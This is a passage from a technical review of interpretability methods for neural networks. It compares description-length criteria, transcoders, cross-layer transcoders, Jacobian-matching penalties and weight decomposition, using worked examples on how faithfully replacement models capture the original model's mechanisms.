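All of these methods leave out the work of understanding the pieces. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, include it as a separate cost. Their representation complexity, $L^{\text{rep}}$, is the number of bits that describe a model's components and how they are connected. Their interpretation complexity, $L^{\text{int}}$, is the cost of relating the components to concepts that a person already has. If $M'$ is a new decomposition of model $M$ that does the same thing in fewer bits, it gives a better explanation only when

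$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) - L^{\text{rep}}(M') \;\geq\; L^{\text{int}}(M') - L^{\text{int}}(M).$$

Under the parsimony criterion, the saving in bits must be at least as large as any increase in the difficulty of understanding the components.

In one worked example, a small linear model identifies an animal and its color from 64 inputs. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each component or connection as 16. As one large matrix, the model takes 2,096 bits. A version with several components takes 1,824, but the part that determines the color also receives information meant for identifying the animal. Removing this unnecessary connection reduces the total to 1,744 bits without making any part harder to understand, so the change is an improvement under the criterion.

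A skip connection is a harder case because replacing many latents with a single matrix may save bits, but it increases interpretation complexity if nobody can describe the matrix. The criterion correctly includes this trade-off, but nobody knows how to measure interpretation complexity. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to components people find easier to understand, such as sparse ones. Fewer bits would then guarantee a better explanation, provided the code ranks components as people would, but ensuring that it does still requires a way to measure how easy they are to understand.

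They also don't count corrections in the total. Like Ayonrinde and colleagues, they set a tolerance for errors and look for the simplest explanation within it, so any error below the tolerance isn't penalized.

### Short explanations can still be opaque

Relabeling shows most clearly that a short description isn't always understandable. If a natural language autoencoder (NLA) consistently writes "dogs" for texts about taxes, its explanations have the same length as truthful ones of the same form, so counting bits can't distinguish them. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept that brevity isn't enough and also require that a person be able to understand each latent without knowing which others are active.

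Sometimes the original network is the shorter description. For example, the GPT-2 small transcoder that Oldfield and colleagues trained has about eight times as many parameters as the MLP it replaces. Someone who counted only total parameters would keep the MLP. The transcoder looks better when one counts what a reader needs for a single token, but that is a different quantity. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, which looks for short descriptions of the weights in use on each token. Researchers want a short description of the computation, but there is no generally accepted way to measure how simple a computation is.

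The result also depends on the language of the description. In the example with animals and colors, suppose each component or connection takes 64 bits instead of 16. The single matrix then takes 2,240 bits and the version with the unnecessary connection takes 2,304, which reverses their order. The version without that connection is still the shortest, at 2,176 bits. Gauderis and colleagues say their constants matter less than the direction of the change, but here the constant determines the direction of one of the two changes.

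A true explanation may also be long. A model that has memorized thousands of unrelated facts probably has no short description, and a strong preference for brevity could lead researchers to leave out mechanisms that are real but rare. Suppose a mechanism affects one token in a million. Over a million tokens, correcting its effect once takes 6,144 bits, and so does adding a latent for it to the dictionary. Explaining the mechanism therefore doesn't lower the bit count, even if it is the one a safety researcher most needs to find.

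None of these methods has been shown to work on a frontier language model. Gross and colleagues proved their bounds for models with one layer, ARC's worked example has 15 AND and OR gates, and Gauderis and colleagues offer a theory with a toy example. For a trained network of realistic size, Fel and colleagues have gone furthest in counting everything an explanation uses, but their network is an image model with 768-dimensional activations.

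### Simpler rules for reporting

Researchers can expose much of the copying without counting bits by always reporting scores with the opaque part removed, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they ran their replacement model without its error terms. This requires no choice of code or tolerance, and most readers can understand the result if the researchers state what they substituted for the removed part.

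For a skip transcoder, researchers could also report how well a linear map does on its own, because the matrix would add little to a bit count. Readers could then see how much the latents add.

Counting the bits in an error vector doesn't require running an altered model, which is an advantage when removing a part would give later layers inputs they have never received. Researchers can also use bits to compare dictionaries with different widths and numbers of active latents, which they can't do fairly with L0. But such comparisons mean little unless the researchers give the precision, the tolerance and the number of tokens over which they spread the dictionary's bits. They should also report the bits for the explanation and for corrections separately, because a reader can't tell from a total of 2,305 bits that 1,687 of them describe an unexplained error.

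## Does removing the copied parts make the replacement compute something else?

When a penalty keeps a transcoder from copying a layer's opaque parts, the transcoder has to match the layer's outputs in some other way. Ideally, its latents are then a readable version of what the layer does. But training rewards only accuracy and sparsity, so it can also produce clearly labeled latents that form a mechanism the original model doesn't have. That could mislead a reader more than an error term would, because an error term doesn't look like an explanation.

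### A latent for something the model doesn't do

Olah constructed a very simple case. The original layer takes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two ReLU neurons per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between -1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer learns almost exactly the original neurons.

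Olah then repeated one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an additional latent, which contributes

$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(w\,p\cdot x - b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are constants. This latent is active on $p$ and outputs $p$. The original layer treats $p$ like any other input, so the latent describes something that the layer doesn't do.

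The sparsity penalty favors memorizing $p$ because the faithful solution needs three active latents on $p$, one for each 1, while the memorizing latent can replace all three. Olah found that the amount of memorization depended on the product of how often $p$ was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was. The ordinary latents for the first three numbers also shifted so that they were no longer active on $p$.

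With $w=1$ and $b=2$, the memorizing latent has an activity of 1 on $p$ and outputs (1, 1, 1) in the first three places, which matches the original layer. If the first input falls to 0.9, the original layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent's activity falls to 0.9 and it outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Random inputs seldom come this close to $p$, so this mistake adds little to the average error.

### Matching the Jacobian

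The Jacobians at $p$ do reflect it. For the first three numbers, they are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the original, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each depends on all three. Olah therefore added the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

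$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2.$$

Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating full Jacobians would be extremely expensive for a real layer, but a random vector $v$ gives the same answer on average:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = K\,\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|_2^2.$$

The constant $K$ depends on how long the random vectors are, and it is 1 if every entry of $v$ is either 1 or -1. For $v = (1,1,1)$, the two products differ by (2, 2, 2) in absolute value, and the squares of these differences sum to 12. For $v = (1,1,-1)$, they differ only in the last entry, by 2, so the sum is 4. Two of the eight possible sign patterns give 12 and the other six give 4, so the average is 6. A training step needs only one such vector and doesn't require writing out either matrix.

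With this penalty, the memorizing latent disappeared, although the latents for the three repeated numbers remained slightly mixed.

A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty without using the right mechanism. For example, a latent that contributes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.999)$ to the first output adds only 0.001 on $p$, but it adds 1 to an entry of the Jacobian. The L1 penalty on such weak activity is almost zero. Olah observed solutions of this kind and found that a tanh penalty, which is closer to a count of active latents, helps significantly. Another option is to penalize each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

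Even without such tricks, a perfect Jacobian match may be undesirable. Suppose the original model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When the feature is present, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for it and nine small ones that come from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would be copying interference that isn't useful to the computation. Olah, who describes these results as very preliminary, recommends matching the Jacobian better but not perfectly. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead uses the Jacobian to train pairs of SAEs so that few input latents affect each output latent. This doesn't test whether the mechanism is the original one.

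### Where real transcoders match the model

Public transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 4B agree with the MLP's Jacobian mostly because of latents that each copy a single neuron. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* counts a latent as a copy if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 1B, such latents made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all latent activations. In the 27B model, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%.

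The other latents matched the Jacobian poorly and varied more between training runs. For one layer, the researchers trained a dictionary of about 32,000 latents twice. About 9,800 latents had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were copies of neurons.

These transcoders are therefore most faithful where they differ least from the original network. A copied neuron is easier to interpret than an error vector, because a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder latent's, though its weaker activations are harder. The copies are active only about a third as often as the neurons, so they may leave out some of these harder cases.

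In the late layers, keeping only the most active neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did. This comparison favors the neurons, since the Jacobian is a sum over neurons. A poor match also doesn't prove that the remaining latents are wrong, because some of the mismatch could be the interference that Olah would rather leave out.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids that uncertainty by testing dictionaries on a model whose true output directions the researchers know. A transcoder had an error of only 1%, but its output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. An SAE did worse, with an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.465.

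### Two steps that become one

Olah notes that there is a limit to how much an ordinary transcoder's computation can differ from the original model's, because it has to match the original after every layer. If two sorting algorithms must have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom to differ, because a latent in an early layer can produce part of a later layer's output directly.

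A group of researchers tested this on a small model that they built by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or -1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer compares each pair:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

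If both pairs differ, two of the first four values are 1 and $i$ is 1. Otherwise $i$ is 0.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second. Of the eight latents it used in the first layer, four activated on the four inputs whose answer is yes and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four activated when a pair matched. Separate transcoders for each layer kept the two steps. Cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer in the original model, but the CLT shows no such connection.

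The training loss encourages this shortcut. An additional second-layer latent adds to the sparsity penalty, while an additional output for an already active latent increases it only a little. Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that depends on the length of all the latent's output vectors concatenated into one. Four output vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate latents with one such vector each would have a total of 4.

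One reader asked the researchers to find inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong answer, arguing that a different mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers liked the idea but replied that two mechanisms can agree on every input. For example, repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school give the same answers, and the researchers said an explanation should show which one a model uses. The reader's standard seems sufficient for most practical purposes if it also covers changes to the model's internals. The CLT fails that broader standard here because it wrongly predicts the effect of cutting the connection.

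The evidence from real language models is less direct. When the researchers trained a CLT on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In a CLT for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from the first two layers. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would a CLT that correctly represents features that persist across layers only once each.

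They also compared two explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from the MIT software license, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". With per-layer transcoders, the graph included latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented license. The CLT's graph had no equivalent latents and connected the answer mainly to latents in the first two layers, as if the model had memorized the text.

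Another reader suggested that this particular CLT might have missed a latent. The researchers answered that the sparsity penalty makes such misses systematic. But different teams trained the CLT and the per-layer transcoders, so other differences in training could also be responsible. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

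They proposed penalizing each of a latent's output vectors separately, which would raise the penalty in the example above from 2 to 4. Someone who had already tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active latents were distributed across layers.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar problem, using a prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen. In the per-layer graph, latents for Copenhagen activate one for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement, although the original model may contain it.

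### Perturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues tested mechanistic faithfulness more broadly by disturbing the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and comparing the resulting changes in later layers. They either changed the activity of a latent or added a vector to the residual stream, with attention patterns frozen in both models. The stored error terms made the two models agree before the disturbance, so any later disagreement came from how they responded to it.

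One layer after the intervention, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ even if the predicted change has the best possible length, so most of the error at this layer was in the direction of the change, not its size. Over more layers, the directions gradually agreed less, and the errors in size became very large.

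Larger CLTs, which reconstruct activations more accurately, were slightly less faithful on this test. Lindsey and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLP. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs. Their squared error was smaller one layer after the intervention, but in the largest per-layer transcoders the errors then accumulated slightly faster. If CLTs often skip steps in real models, this test doesn't show that skipping steps makes them much less faithful overall.

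In another experiment, the researchers removed each latent in the graphs for 20 prompts individually and measured the effect on later latents. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. This is good evidence that the graphs can help choose which experiments to run, but weaker evidence for the exact edge weights, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the effects and the researchers also ignored their sign.

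### Decomposing the original weights

Bushnaq and colleagues try to avoid invented mechanisms by splitting up the original network's weights. Their method divides each weight matrix into many simple parts and a remainder $\Delta$. It keeps the original nonlinear functions, so any selection of parts is a set of weights that the original architecture could have had.

This method also has a trivial solution, which is to treat the whole matrix as one part. Requiring every part to have rank 1 rules that out. A less obvious cheat is to invent one part per input, each producing the right output only on its own input, and then add another part, supposedly never needed, so that the parts sum to the true weights. Each input would need only one part, but the decomposition would be a lookup table.

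The training loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Importance | Needing many parts on a token |
| Frequency | Parts that are needed on many tokens |
| Random reconstruction | Changed predictions when unneeded parts are weakened at random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions when a search weakens unneeded parts in the most harmful way it can find |
| Remainder | A large $\Delta$ |

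A second network predicts the importance $g$ of each part on each token, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the part by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

A part with importance 1 always stays intact. A part with importance 0 can be removed fully, partly or not at all, and the model's predictions should stay the same.

The lookup table fails this requirement because the parts invented for other inputs count as unneeded, and switching some of them on would ruin the output. The requirement also exposes parts that cancel each other. If one part adds 3 to a value and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the value, so the method has to count both as needed.

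The frequency term discourages using a single part for two unrelated jobs. A part needed on $n$ tokens has a frequency penalty proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$, which is about 4,480 for 500 tokens. Two parts needed on 250 tokens each total about 3,990, so splitting the part lowers the penalty.

The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the predictions should stay roughly the same whether all, some or none of it is included. This requirement is much stricter than the treatment of an error node, which always supplies its full stored value.

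### How well the parts hold up

Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions of their 67-million-parameter model with half, twice and four times the usual number of available parts. The number of parts in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, partly because larger transcoders split existing latents into narrower ones. The stable number in the decompositions suggests that the parts reflect something in the model and not just how many the researchers allowed.

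The decomposition also raised the loss by a similar amount, 0.32 to 0.42, whether the researchers replaced one MLP or all four, and whether later layers received original or altered inputs. Some transcoders raised it by as little as 0.13 under the exact conditions of their training, but did much worse under other conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the decomposition's higher loss as an expected result of not learning to compensate for particular errors.

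One of their examples shows how a selection of real parts can still give a false account. On the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing certain outputs of one attention layer lowers this to 0.015, so the model depends on them. The researchers then removed the same outputs from a small set of parts chosen to explain the prediction. With all other parts switched off, the probability of ">" stayed near 1, so this test missed the dependence. The probability fell to 0.021 when the other parts were switched on in the most harmful combination the search found.

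The full decomposition doesn't reliably pass the adversarial test. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unneeded parts, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some of these combinations can therefore completely change the model's predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues, like Olah, don't want a perfect score. Unused parts each add a little interference, which normally averages out. But if a search removes only the parts whose interference is negative, the positive interference adds up. During evaluation, they make the search remove the same combination of parts across a whole batch of texts, so that it finds systematic faults more than accidents of one input. They still think a much more robust decomposition is possible.

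Different training runs also produce different parts. The vectors that make up a part had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with their closest match in another run, compared with 0.81 for the output vectors of per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. There may be several equally valid ways to divide the weights, in which case no single list of parts gives the model's only true mechanisms.

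The network that chooses the parts is also opaque. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It receives activations from every layer and from later tokens, so its choice of parts could carry information about the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training on the chosen parts alone makes almost perfect reconstruction trivial without capturing more of the model's computation. Switching unchosen parts back on limits this problem, but doesn't explain how the network chooses.

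### What one method can reasonably achieve

A method can't eliminate copying and also match the original under every possible change, because a perfect match would have to include the interference. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing the required robustness on the changes researchers will actually make. For example, someone deleting a model's knowledge of biology needs to know that removing the relevant parts won't affect its knowledge of other subjects, but the explanation doesn't have to predict the effect of every strange combination of parts.

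For the changes that matter, a substitute should respond as the original does, even without stored errors or frozen attention patterns. Researchers also need to vary any part that remains opaque, as the adversarial test does with $\Delta$, and report how much the result depends on it. A short description length or latents that stay stable under paraphrasing can't replace this test, since a substitute could have either and still use the wrong mechanism.

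Someone must be able to predict those responses from the description without running the substitute. The more faithful methods don't yet make this possible. Mixtures of linear transforms match the MLP's Jacobian better than transcoders do, but researchers struggle to say what the transforms compute. The parts that Bushnaq and colleagues found are active on recognizable kinds of text about as consistently as transcoder latents, if we ignore cases where a part has very little importance. But their graphs show how strongly one part influences another, not the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from a graph alone.
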